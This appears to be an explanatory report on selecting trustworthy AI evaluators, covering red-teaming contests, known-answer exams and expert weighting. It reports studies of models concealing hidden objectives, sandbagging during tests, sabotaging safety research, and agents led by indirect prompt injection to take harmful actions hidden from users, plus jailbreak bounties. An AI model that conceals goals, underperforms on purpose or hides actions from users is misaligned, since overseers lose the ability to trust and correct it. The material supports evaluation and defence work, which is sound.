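# Selecting trustworthy evaluators for AI systems when their judgements cannot be checked

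## What AI evaluators judge, and who can check them

AI evaluation means judging what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator is any person or organisation that does this. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluate their own systems, and OpenAI has also let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Companies use the results to decide whether a model is fit to release. Governments, customers and users rely on the same results, mostly second-hand, to decide whether to trust it.

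Everyone who relies on AI evaluators needs a way to tell the good from the bad, and the field has been slow to develop one. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, told a workshop that year that no clear framework set out which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas.

### Four kinds of evaluator

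Paid raters compare or score a model's answers, usually many short ones. A typical rater sees two answers to the same question and labels the better or the more harmful one. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used set of about 38,000 such human comparisons, built in 2022 on Anthropic's "helpful/harmless" scheme. Harm in that set means whatever the people comparing the answers took to be harmful, so it is hard to say whether they were right.

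Subject experts have knowledge of their field that AI companies mostly lack. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biology scenarios from start to finish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the panel used a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave usable step-by-step guidance and where it only summarised.

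Red-teamers attack a system, with permission, to find its failures. They deliver a working attack, which may be a prompt, a conversation or a procedure. For example, Steph Guerra's team at the research organisation RAND tested open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Guerra reports in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the team found removing the safeguards trivial and cheap.

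Assessment organisations weigh many kinds of evidence and argue for a conclusion. METR, a nonprofit, analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed the company's staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR gave Anthropic a full report of roughly 100 pages and published a shorter one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

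These kinds of evaluator overlap. RAND is an organisation, but its staff did the work of red-teamers, and an assessment organisation may well employ subject experts. For someone choosing evaluators, what an evaluator produces matters more than their job title, because labels, scores, working attacks and argued conclusions differ a lot in how easily others can check them.

### Competence and honesty

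A selector needs an evaluator to be both competent and honest. Competence is the ability to reach the right judgement, which includes noticing when a test has gone wrong. Honesty is the willingness to report that judgement unaltered, even when a different one would benefit the client or the evaluator. An incompetent evaluator who misses a flaw and reports in good faith that the system looks safe can write the same report, word for word, as a dishonest evaluator who finds the flaw and leaves it out.

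Companies' own requirements roughly follow this line. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing advanced models, including how evaluations can mislead, and for independence, meaning that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Independence is an imperfect stand-in for honesty, though. It removes some reasons to slant a report, but an evaluator with no equity may still want the company to invite it back.

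*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, lists two further requirements from the same announcement: access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. These are terms of the agreement, so testing candidates will not reveal them. An able and honest evaluator who cannot see the relevant part of the system can still produce a worthless report.

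Competence and honesty also call for different evidence. An exam on known-answer cases (test items for which the tester already has the correct judgement) measures skill but provides little evidence of honesty, because the candidate has nothing to gain by hiding a flaw. A declaration of financial interests is relevant to honesty, but an incompetent evaluator could also have no conflicts to declare.

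### Who can check a judgement

Anyone can check some judgements. If a red-teamer reports that a certain prompt gets a public chatbot to write a threatening letter, a sceptic can try the prompt. RAND's result on open-weight models is nearly as easy to check, since anyone can download the models, though repeating the work takes some technical skill.

Only specialists can check some other judgements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a Virology Capabilities Test of practical laboratory problems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. A lay reader cannot tell whether a model's answer to one of these problems is right, and quite often a virologist cannot either. Arguments can be as hard to check as laboratory advice. In May 2026 METR (2026) published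 a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, and few readers could weigh that part's argument for themselves.

Anyone can check a third group of judgements, but only later. METR's researchers saw no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck that would slow Anthropic's progress within the following 12 months. By November 2027 most people who follow AI will have a fair idea whether that was right.

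Some judgements cannot be checked by anyone, such as whether a model would make the difference for someone trying to build a biological weapon. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, design and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra told RAND that testing this risk end to end is really hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of single steps. If no attack ever comes, the model may have been harmless, or nobody may have tried. After an attack, investigators would have to work out whether the attacker would have managed without the model, and they could not replay events without it to find out.

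Three things make a judgement harder to check. The evidence may be so difficult that too few people have the skill to follow it. The harm may be rare or lie in the future, so the facts that would settle the matter do not exist yet. Secrecy can also mean that only insiders can check a judgement that anyone could otherwise have checked.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how secrecy can make an evaluator's judgements hard to check. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said publicly that people must therefore rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a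 road map for others to go faster". That is a real reason for secrecy, and the reasons are stronger still for dangerous biology. But secrecy is a decision that someone can revise or narrow. When judgements are hard to check because the subject is difficult, more hours from better experts slowly help. Judgements about a harm that has not happened can be checked only by waiting, and if the harm is rare enough, even waiting may not settle them.

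### Evaluation as a credence good

Services like this have what economists call credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the service. In 1970 Phillip Nelson had separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from those a buyer learns by use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities in 1973, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ is diseased, though the patient feels the same afterwards either way. The person who diagnoses the problem often also sells the cure, and so has an incentive to sell unneeded work. Darby and Karni argued that competition does not eliminate this sort of fraud, because checking costs the buyer something, though repeat custom and reputation limit it.

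An evaluation report has search, experience and credence qualities. A client can see the price and the staff list beforehand, and learns from experience whether the report arrives on time and reads well. The truth of its central judgement is a credence quality. Someone choosing an evaluator risks rewarding the qualities they can observe and assuming that the judgement is also true.

A patient with suspected appendicitis wants the right diagnosis, but a company paying for an AI evaluation may prefer a favourable result. Most of the people a wrong result would harm are not involved in the evaluation.

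### Failures can be shown, their absence cannot

Some evaluation findings are easier to check than others, even on the same system. When an evaluator reports a failure, they can share the prompt, and another person can run it on the same model to see whether the failure recurs. This check is often imperfect because models vary from run to run, companies patch the weakness or withdraw the version, and people may disagree over whether an output counts as harmful.

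A null finding, a report that an evaluator looked for a flaw and found none, cannot be checked in the same way. The flaw may be absent, or the evaluator may have lacked the skill, time or access to find it, or the will to report it. CSET (2025), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A second null finding does not prove that the flaw is absent either, because the two evaluators may share a blind spot. How strong the evidence from a null finding is depends on the evaluator's hit rate, the share of real flaws that the evaluator finds. The discussion of contests and bounties covers the arithmetic.

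Evaluators are more likely to be caught inventing a failure, which someone may try to reproduce, than inventing a null finding or getting one by not looking very hard. A selector should therefore be far more demanding about whose null findings to trust than about whose reports of failure to trust.

METR's statement on bottlenecks is also a null finding, but its researchers added that their view had changed during the assessment and that they might be missing some bottlenecks. Readers learn more about an evaluator from caveats like these than from a confident all-clear.

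### Who chooses, and what they can see

The company being evaluated usually chooses the evaluator. It can see its own system, the evaluator's methods and the full report, and it decides how much the evaluator sees. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in staff from four outside organisations as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Researchers had already worried that control over access and publication gives AI companies too much influence over their reviewers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

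A government can also choose evaluators, or run its own, as the United Kingdom does with its AI Security Institute. It may know things about likely attackers that no company knows, but its access to the system depends on what the law or a voluntary agreement requires the company to show. Customers can check less. A hospital buying a model can read the published reports and run a trial on its own cases, which will reveal everyday errors but is unlikely to reveal rare or deliberately hidden ones.

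The public sees only what the others release, and for most of the time evaluators were building their reputations, that included very little about the evaluators themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems published between 2023 and early 2025. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise and three described their background. The paper also scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered various topics. Access and resources averaged 0.35. The topic that includes how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them averaged 0.15, the lowest of all. Only three reports scored above zero on that topic, all from AI developers describing their own models. The seven by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. Disclosure has since improved in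 places. For example, METR's November 2026 report opens by stating what Anthropic had the right to cut.

### Reputation, track record and public test

Because of that gap, people come to rely on reputation instead of evidence. An evaluator's reputation is what others believe about it, with or without evidence. Its track record is how its past judgements compare with what turned out to be true. A public test is a contest, bounty or open trial whose results outsiders can see.

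METR's reputation once ran ahead of its track record. Its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude led people to describe it as an auditor of both. METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that the work had been informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. Turning down undeserved credit is some evidence of METR's honesty, but it adds nothing to its track record, because no one could compare a judgement with an outcome.

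An evaluator can build a track record only on judgements that can eventually be checked, including forecasts once their date arrives. Selectors most want a trustworthy evaluator for the judgements nobody can check. They therefore have to infer performance on those judgements from the evaluator's track record on other questions, and every method of selection depends on how well that inference holds.

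### The case of the biology office

Later worked examples share one invented case. A government office must decide whether a new AI model gives dangerous help in biology, and must choose evaluators from among virologists, red-teamers and assessment organisations. The office's staff may read everything the evaluators produce, but they are not biologists. Everyone else will see only the evaluators' names and the conclusion, because the test questions and the model's answers could help an attacker. The office's question breaks up into several, some easier to check than others.

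| What the office needs to know | Who could check the answer without secrecy | Who can check it with secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse a plainly dangerous request? | Anyone | The office's staff |
| Is its advice on a laboratory procedure correct? | Specialists | Specialists whom the office admits |
| Will its safeguards hold for a year after release? | Anyone, but only later | Anyone, but only later, if successful attacks come to light |
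| Would it carry a novice as far as a working weapon? | Nobody | Nobody |

The office could disclose a little more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations that covers what the tests measure, how the testers ran them and how the results fed into decisions. An office can often publish this information without publishing the questions, and outside specialists could then spot a badly designed test. They still couldn't check whether the evaluators read the answers correctly. If the evaluators report that they found nothing dangerous, the office will probably clear the model, and neither its staff nor anyone outside will be able to tell from the report whether the search was thorough.

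## Test candidates on cases whose answers are known

The simplest way to find out whether people can judge AI systems is to give them cases with known answers and count how many they get right. The counting takes no expertise. The staff of the biology office cannot tell whether a piece of laboratory advice is sound, but they can compare a candidate's answers with a key. It is harder to get a trustworthy key and to work out whether a good score predicts good judgement on cases that have no key.

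### Writing the cases

Suppose the office wants virologists who can judge a model's advice on laboratory procedures. It could collect advice on harmless procedures from a similar model, and would then need to establish whether each piece is sound. The answer is most certain when someone has deliberately added a flaw to the advice. In some other cases, the outcome provides the answer, for example when a laboratory followed the advice and the procedure failed. For the rest, the office has to rely on the opinion of established experts, and a candidate who disagrees with them may be wrong or may know more than they do.

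People who did not write the cases should confirm them. Two specialists can work through the whole set separately, without the key, and the office can then review every case where either specialist's answer differs from the key. Some answers in the key will turn out to be wrong, and some cases will be ambiguous. Dropping every case on which a specialist slipped would leave a test nearly anyone can pass. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a proficiency test must be able to separate the best performers from the worst. To do that, its items have to vary in difficulty. Items can also be too hard. An office that borrowed questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test and required 15 right answers out of 20 would turn away practically every specialist who applied.

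The set also needs the right mixture of sound and flawed advice. If the office drew 20 cases at random from real output, perhaps 4 would contain a serious error. A candidate who called everything sound would get 16 right, which looks respectable, with a hit rate of zero. AI projects usually guard against this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance alone would produce:

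kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 80% of the answers in the key are "sound", a candidate who answers "sound" every time will agree with the key on 80% of cases without examining any of them. Chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, though. In the human checks for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), nearly every item deserved the label "correct", and kappa between the three expert checkers was only 0.067. They cannot have differed much, since overall they agreed with the AI-generated labels they were checking 95.7% of the time. The paper therefore adds an adjusted kappa that corrects for lopsided labels. That is reasonable there, but on the office's 20 cases a candidate who never found a flaw would get an adjusted kappa of 0.6. It is simpler to make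 about half of the test cases flawed and report both the hit rate and the share of sound cases on which the candidate raised a false alarm.

### What a pass is worth

The tester should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. For example, a test might have 20 independent cases and a pass mark of 15. If a good candidate judges each case correctly 80% of the time and a weak candidate 60% of the time, the good candidate has about an 80% chance of passing and the weak one about 13%. The binomial formula gives these figures by adding the chances of getting exactly 15, 16, and so on up to 20 cases right.

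How well this filter works depends on who applies. If 100 people apply and 20 of them are good, about 16 of the good candidates and about 10 of the 80 weak ones will pass. Only about 62% of the office's new evaluators would then be good, and the rest would get two cases in five wrong.

| Test | A good candidate (80%) passes | A weak candidate (60%) passes | Passers who are good, if one applicant in five is |
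|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, pass mark 8 | 68% | 17% | 50% |
| 20 cases, pass mark 15 | 80% | 13% | 62% |
| 20 cases, pass mark 17 | 41% | 2% | 87% |
| 50 cases, pass mark 38 | 81% | 1% | 94% |

Raising the pass mark to 17 increases the share of good candidates among those who pass, but it rejects most of the good candidates, which is too many for an office with only a handful of cleared virologists to choose from. Using 50 cases keeps the good candidates and rejects nearly all the weak ones, but experts must write and confirm 30 more cases, and the test takes every candidate longer. This is easy when the task is rating short answers, but a red-teamer may need days for a single case, which makes 50 cases impractical.

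The quality of the applicants matters about as much as the length of the test. If half of them are good, 86% of those who pass the 20-case test are good, with no extra cases.

Real candidates do not fall into just two types. Someone who is right 70% of the time passes the 20-case test 42% of the time and the 50-case test 22% of the time, and whether that person should be accepted depends on the job. Resits are a less obvious problem, because a weak candidate who may take the 20-case test three times, with fresh cases each time, has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once.

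### Entry exams and hidden checks in AI projects

The most detailed published screening in AI is of people who label text, and some of it is demanding. For a set of 10,000 everyday moral dilemmas in Chinese, *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) required candidates to have a master's degree, score 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory exam, and reach a kappa above 0.75 against a reference set on 50 practice cases. Successful candidates then trained, with as many practice rounds as they needed, and sat another closed-book exam of 50 cases at the same standard. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.75 on 50 cases requires at least 44 right answers. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 77% chance of reaching that, and someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 10% chance.

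This test is hard, and its reference set holds experts' verdicts on questions of value. A candidate who passes has shown that they apply the experts' standard reliably, which is what that project needed, but the score doesn't measure moral insight.

Other projects set easier requirements. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) required annotators of Bangladeshi social media comments to reach a kappa of 0.65, and all 14 did, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. The scores alone don't show whether the applicants were good or the pass mark was low. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, required undergraduates to classify at least 8 of 10 items correctly before checking questions in their subject. For another stage of the work, 24 of 33 crowd workers passed a ten-item test. The top row of the table applies to tests of this size. If one applicant in five is good, an applicant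 who passes has about an even chance of being good.

However long an exam is, candidates know they are sitting it. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that forensic analysts treat declared tests differently from routine casework, and that such tests are often too easy. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* reports that laboratories may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they analyse a real sample once. It also mentions anecdotes of laboratories halting other work to concentrate on the test. The remedy is to hide known-answer cases in the ordinary workload. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center did this in six sections, including firearms and toxicology. The center first studied how real evidence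 reaches each section, so that the fake cases would arrive in the same way.

AI projects call such cases golden questions or attention checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a scheme in which the company mixes them into paid work, estimates each rater's quality from them, and bases pay on the estimate. How much the company learns about a rater depends on how many golden questions the rater sees. The Bangladeshi project used a rate of 2%, so a rater had to label 2,500 comments to see 50 hidden cases. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 5–10%, which cuts that to between 500 and 1,000 items. The project behind *MultiProSE* (2025), a set of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda and emotion, put 100 known texts into every round and discarded all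 the work of anyone who scored below 70%. It also told annotators when they got a known text wrong, which helps them learn but reveals which texts are tests, so the tester needs a steady supply of new ones.

Careful screening does not guarantee expert judgement. Deng and colleagues gave crowd workers an entry exam that mirrored the real task, required a minimum approval record, and rejected every submission that failed hidden checks. The workers' judgements still matched those of experts less well than the judgements of an automated system built on GPT-4o did.

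An answer key written by an AI model is a poor test for people who will judge AI systems, because it would mark down candidates who notice what the model misses. *Auto-Features* (2026), which concerns car features in adverts, scored 44 annotator identities against a language model's labels. The rule fixed in advance flagged an annotator only for poor agreement with both the model and fellow annotators, and it flagged nobody because few items had a second human label. The project then removed two identities for poor agreement with the model alone, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23. A manual review confirmed that both had misread the task, but one of the kappas was based on only six records, and the project had to set aside its own rule to remove them. These weaknesses matter little when the task is labelling car features.

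*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert opinion. Candidates for its panels work through pre-scored cases and deliberately ambiguous ones, and the company assesses how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not whether their answers match. This suits questions on which good experts differ, but somebody must judge the reasoning, and the biology office has nobody who can.

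In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long AI-written text. Only 22% reported any procedure to ensure the quality of the judgements, and 6% reported filtering out bad data. The median paper gave 7 of the 20 details that the review looked for, and no paper gave all of them, even though the review credited even a minimal mention. Some papers may have screened their raters without reporting it, but a reader can't tell which. Half of the papers that described their raters said they had used domain experts, but this was the papers' own label.

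Mei and colleagues also tested their own readers, which few of the papers they reviewed had done. After three weeks of training, three assistants agreed with the lead researchers on 73% of questions. They were deciding whether a paper mentions something, which is presumably easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Cooke's classical model

A pass mark wastes information, because a candidate with 15 right answers and one with 20 can both pass and their opinions then count the same. The classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, scores experts and weights their opinions by their scores. Risk analysts have used it for volcanic hazards, ice sheets and food-borne disease. It suits questions whose answer is an uncertain number, such as how many of 100 novices would complete a given laboratory step with an AI model's help.

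*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure. The analyst first asks the experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three figures: a low one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These figures divide the number line into four bins. If the expert's sense of uncertainty is right, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

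The calibration score measures how well they do. With N seed questions, write s for the share of true answers that fell into a bin and p for the share that should have. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum, over the four bins, of s × ln(s / p)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least that large by luck, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. The information score measures how tight the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over every value that anyone considered plausible. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the weighted panel, scored as though it were one more expert, the best result on the seed questions.

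Here are three imaginary experts with 20 seed questions each. The calibration scores follow from the formula; the information scores are assumptions.

| Expert | True answers in each bin (expected: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Information | Weight before any cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Slightly too sure | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Much too sure | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | under 0.1% |

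The third expert gave the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most impressive in a meeting, but has almost no influence. The method appeals to a selector who cannot follow the subject because confident experts lose their weight unless their answers to the seed questions justify their confidence.

Some evidence suggests that the scores track expertise. In an experiment recounted in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), teachers at a technical institution beat their students on both scores when the questions were technical. But according to the same source, the method's early successes in 45 studies could not show that the weights would help on other questions, because the analysts measured the weighted panels on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

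Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested performance weighting on held-out questions in their 2017 paper, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For each of 33 studies carried out since 2006, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the panel on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by the product of calibration and information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. However, the gain came from tighter ranges, and the performance-weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions than the equally weighted panels. The overall result should therefore be less reassuring to a selector who mainly fears overconfidence.

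The number of seed questions matters, and so does how closely related they are. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. Calleo shows that related seeds carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a whole set of questions depends on one surprising event, every expert misses them together. In simulations with related seeds, a test that should fail 5% of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seeds, the questions held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The same applies to an ordinary exam, where 50 cases from one virus family carry less information than 50 unrelated cases.

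*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to AI models instead of people, weighting several models by their answers to exam-style questions. With five seeds per subject, the method reached 85.85% accuracy, behind a rival weighting scheme at 86.52%. With fifty seeds, Cooke's method led, 87.42% to 86.78%. These margins are small, but they are consistent with the other results: with few seeds, the elaborate method may do no better than a simple one.

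### Flaws planted in AI systems

Seed questions and exams test knowledge, but red-teamers and assessment organisations have to search for faults. To test this skill, the tester builds a fault into a system and asks candidates to investigate the system.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to produce whatever the automated scorers in its training would rate highly, even where those scorers were mistaken, and the model did not reveal this goal when asked. Four teams that did not know the goal had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model, much as a customer can, and failed. Because only one team had such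 limited access, the exercise can't show how much of its failure was due to access and how much to skill. It still makes sense to test candidates with the access they will have on the job, because a team that succeeds with the training data might fail without it.

Every team in that game investigated the same flawed model, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, that included harmless models. One group prepared five models. Three were harmless and two were sandbagging, meaning they concealed what they could do during tests. Another group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They classified one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to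 retrain the models, they got two of the five right, slightly below the average of two and a half from tossing a coin.

The investigators were capable and had prepared their methods beforehand, so their score doesn't show that they were incompetent. Perhaps no one can do the task reliably yet, in which case it is no better at separating good candidates from bad than a test that everyone passes. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (counting a practice round) and a single team are too few to estimate detection rates. Their scoring rule is still worth copying. To win outright, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was, and a referee had to find their evidence readable.

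A larger study of a related task had a similar outcome. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits of honest and sabotaged research. Their suspicions separated the two with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A candidate's hit rate also depends on which flaws were planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator try to identify them. With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and another in 17 of 64. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in. People may find different flaws hard to detect than an AI does, but I see no reason to expect that they find all flaws equally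 easy. A claim that a candidate finds 80% of planted flaws is therefore incomplete without a description of those flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so candidates can practise on them, and a selector should plant something new.

An evaluator can also look better than it is if only its hits are counted. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models, mixed in 8 clean ones, and fixed the answer key and judging rules before any audit began. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but small irregularities, but they averaged about seven per run, and whoever commissioned the audit would have to sort through them to find the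 important flaw. A script written specifically to look for the expected kinds of flaw found all 24.

### Whether the skill carries over

Nobody can test directly whether people who do well on cases with known answers also do well on cases without them, since the comparison needs the missing answers. The nearest substitute is a field where the answer arrives after the judgement, such as breast screening. Mammogram readers decide whether to recall a woman, and the health service eventually finds out who had cancer. The UK also requires its readers to take part in a test scheme, PERFORMS. It supplies sets of 60 cases twice a year, with many difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*).

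*The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) describes an early regional study that found a strong correlation between cancer detection in the test and in real life. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) then matched 447 readers' test scores to three years of their real decisions. Readers who were good in practice at both catching cancers and not recalling healthy women had significantly higher test scores than readers who did badly on both. This shows that the test measures something relevant, but the published statistics imply that a reader's real-life group accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores, which is far too little for judging a reader by one score.

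A smaller study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, found a closer link with a slightly different outcome, the change in readers' real detection rates from one period to the next. Among 41 readers, that change correlated at 0.69 with hit rates on a test set and at −0.53 with the ability to correctly clear healthy cases. Combining the two test scores into one accuracy figure would have obscured both correlations.

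Breast screening is close to a best case for this kind of testing, because the test images are of the same kind as the real ones and readers see a steady flow of cases. No comparable study of AI evaluators seems to exist, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one yet, because it would need a few hundred evaluators with years of recorded judgements and known outcomes.

Accuracy on known cases is more likely to carry over to unknown ones for some kinds of judgement than for others. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition deserves trust when the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Checking a model's laboratory advice meets these conditions fairly well, because virologists regularly see procedures work and fail. A high score on 50 pieces of advice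 with known outcomes is therefore probably some evidence of how well a candidate will judge the fifty-first. Judging whether a model would help a novice get as far as a working weapon doesn't meet the conditions at all, because nobody has had practice with feedback on that question. A candidate's score on laboratory advice is relevant to only one step of it.

The office can at least test whether candidates notice when they cannot judge a case. It can take a case with a known answer, remove the one document that settles it, and allow "the evidence does not show" as an answer. A candidate who still confidently clears the model has made the kind of mistake that should worry the office most, and its staff can spot that mistake without knowing any biology.

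## Use public contests and bounties to find red-teamers

People choosing red-teamers often don't need an answer key, because others can usually repeat a successful attack. A company or government can invite strangers to attack a system and see who succeeds. Raters and assessment organisations can't compete this way, because their judgements don't come with a demonstration that others can repeat.

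### How contests and bounties work

An open contest admits anyone who registers and usually lasts a few weeks. A bounty pays for each success that meets its terms and may be open only to people the organiser has approved. In a public demonstration, a developer puts a guarded system on a website and lets any visitor try to break it, sometimes for a prize.

In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, took short turns trying to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. A short turn shows little about a person's skill, and later contests have given entrants weeks. The security company Gray Swan (2024) drew 631 people to its first contest in the autumn of 2024, which offered $40,000 in prizes.

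*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Entrants attacked 22 AI models acting as agents, with simulated tools for jobs such as shopping or looking up medical records. The organisers hid the models' names. Each of the 44 scenarios specified something the agent must not do, and entrants scored by making the agent do it. An automated judge ruled first, and entrants who disagreed could appeal to human experts. The $171,800 in prizes went to people with the most successes, to the fastest, and to the first to break a given model in a given scenario. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario.

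Gray Swan has since run a series of contests on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an entrant had to make the agent take a harmful action, which a program checked, and hide this from the user, which an AI judge scored. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five more rounds up to August 2026.

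The newest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October 2026. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned new scenarios every week until 2 November. A person has to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

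In August 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike launched an online game with $100,000 in prizes. According to its *Agents of Chaos* (2026), "anyone who can type" can play. Mozilla backs 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a standing scheme that pays $500 for a low-severity finding and $2,500 for a medium one.

### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty to test filters that block dangerous content in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty in unusual detail. The company wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field.

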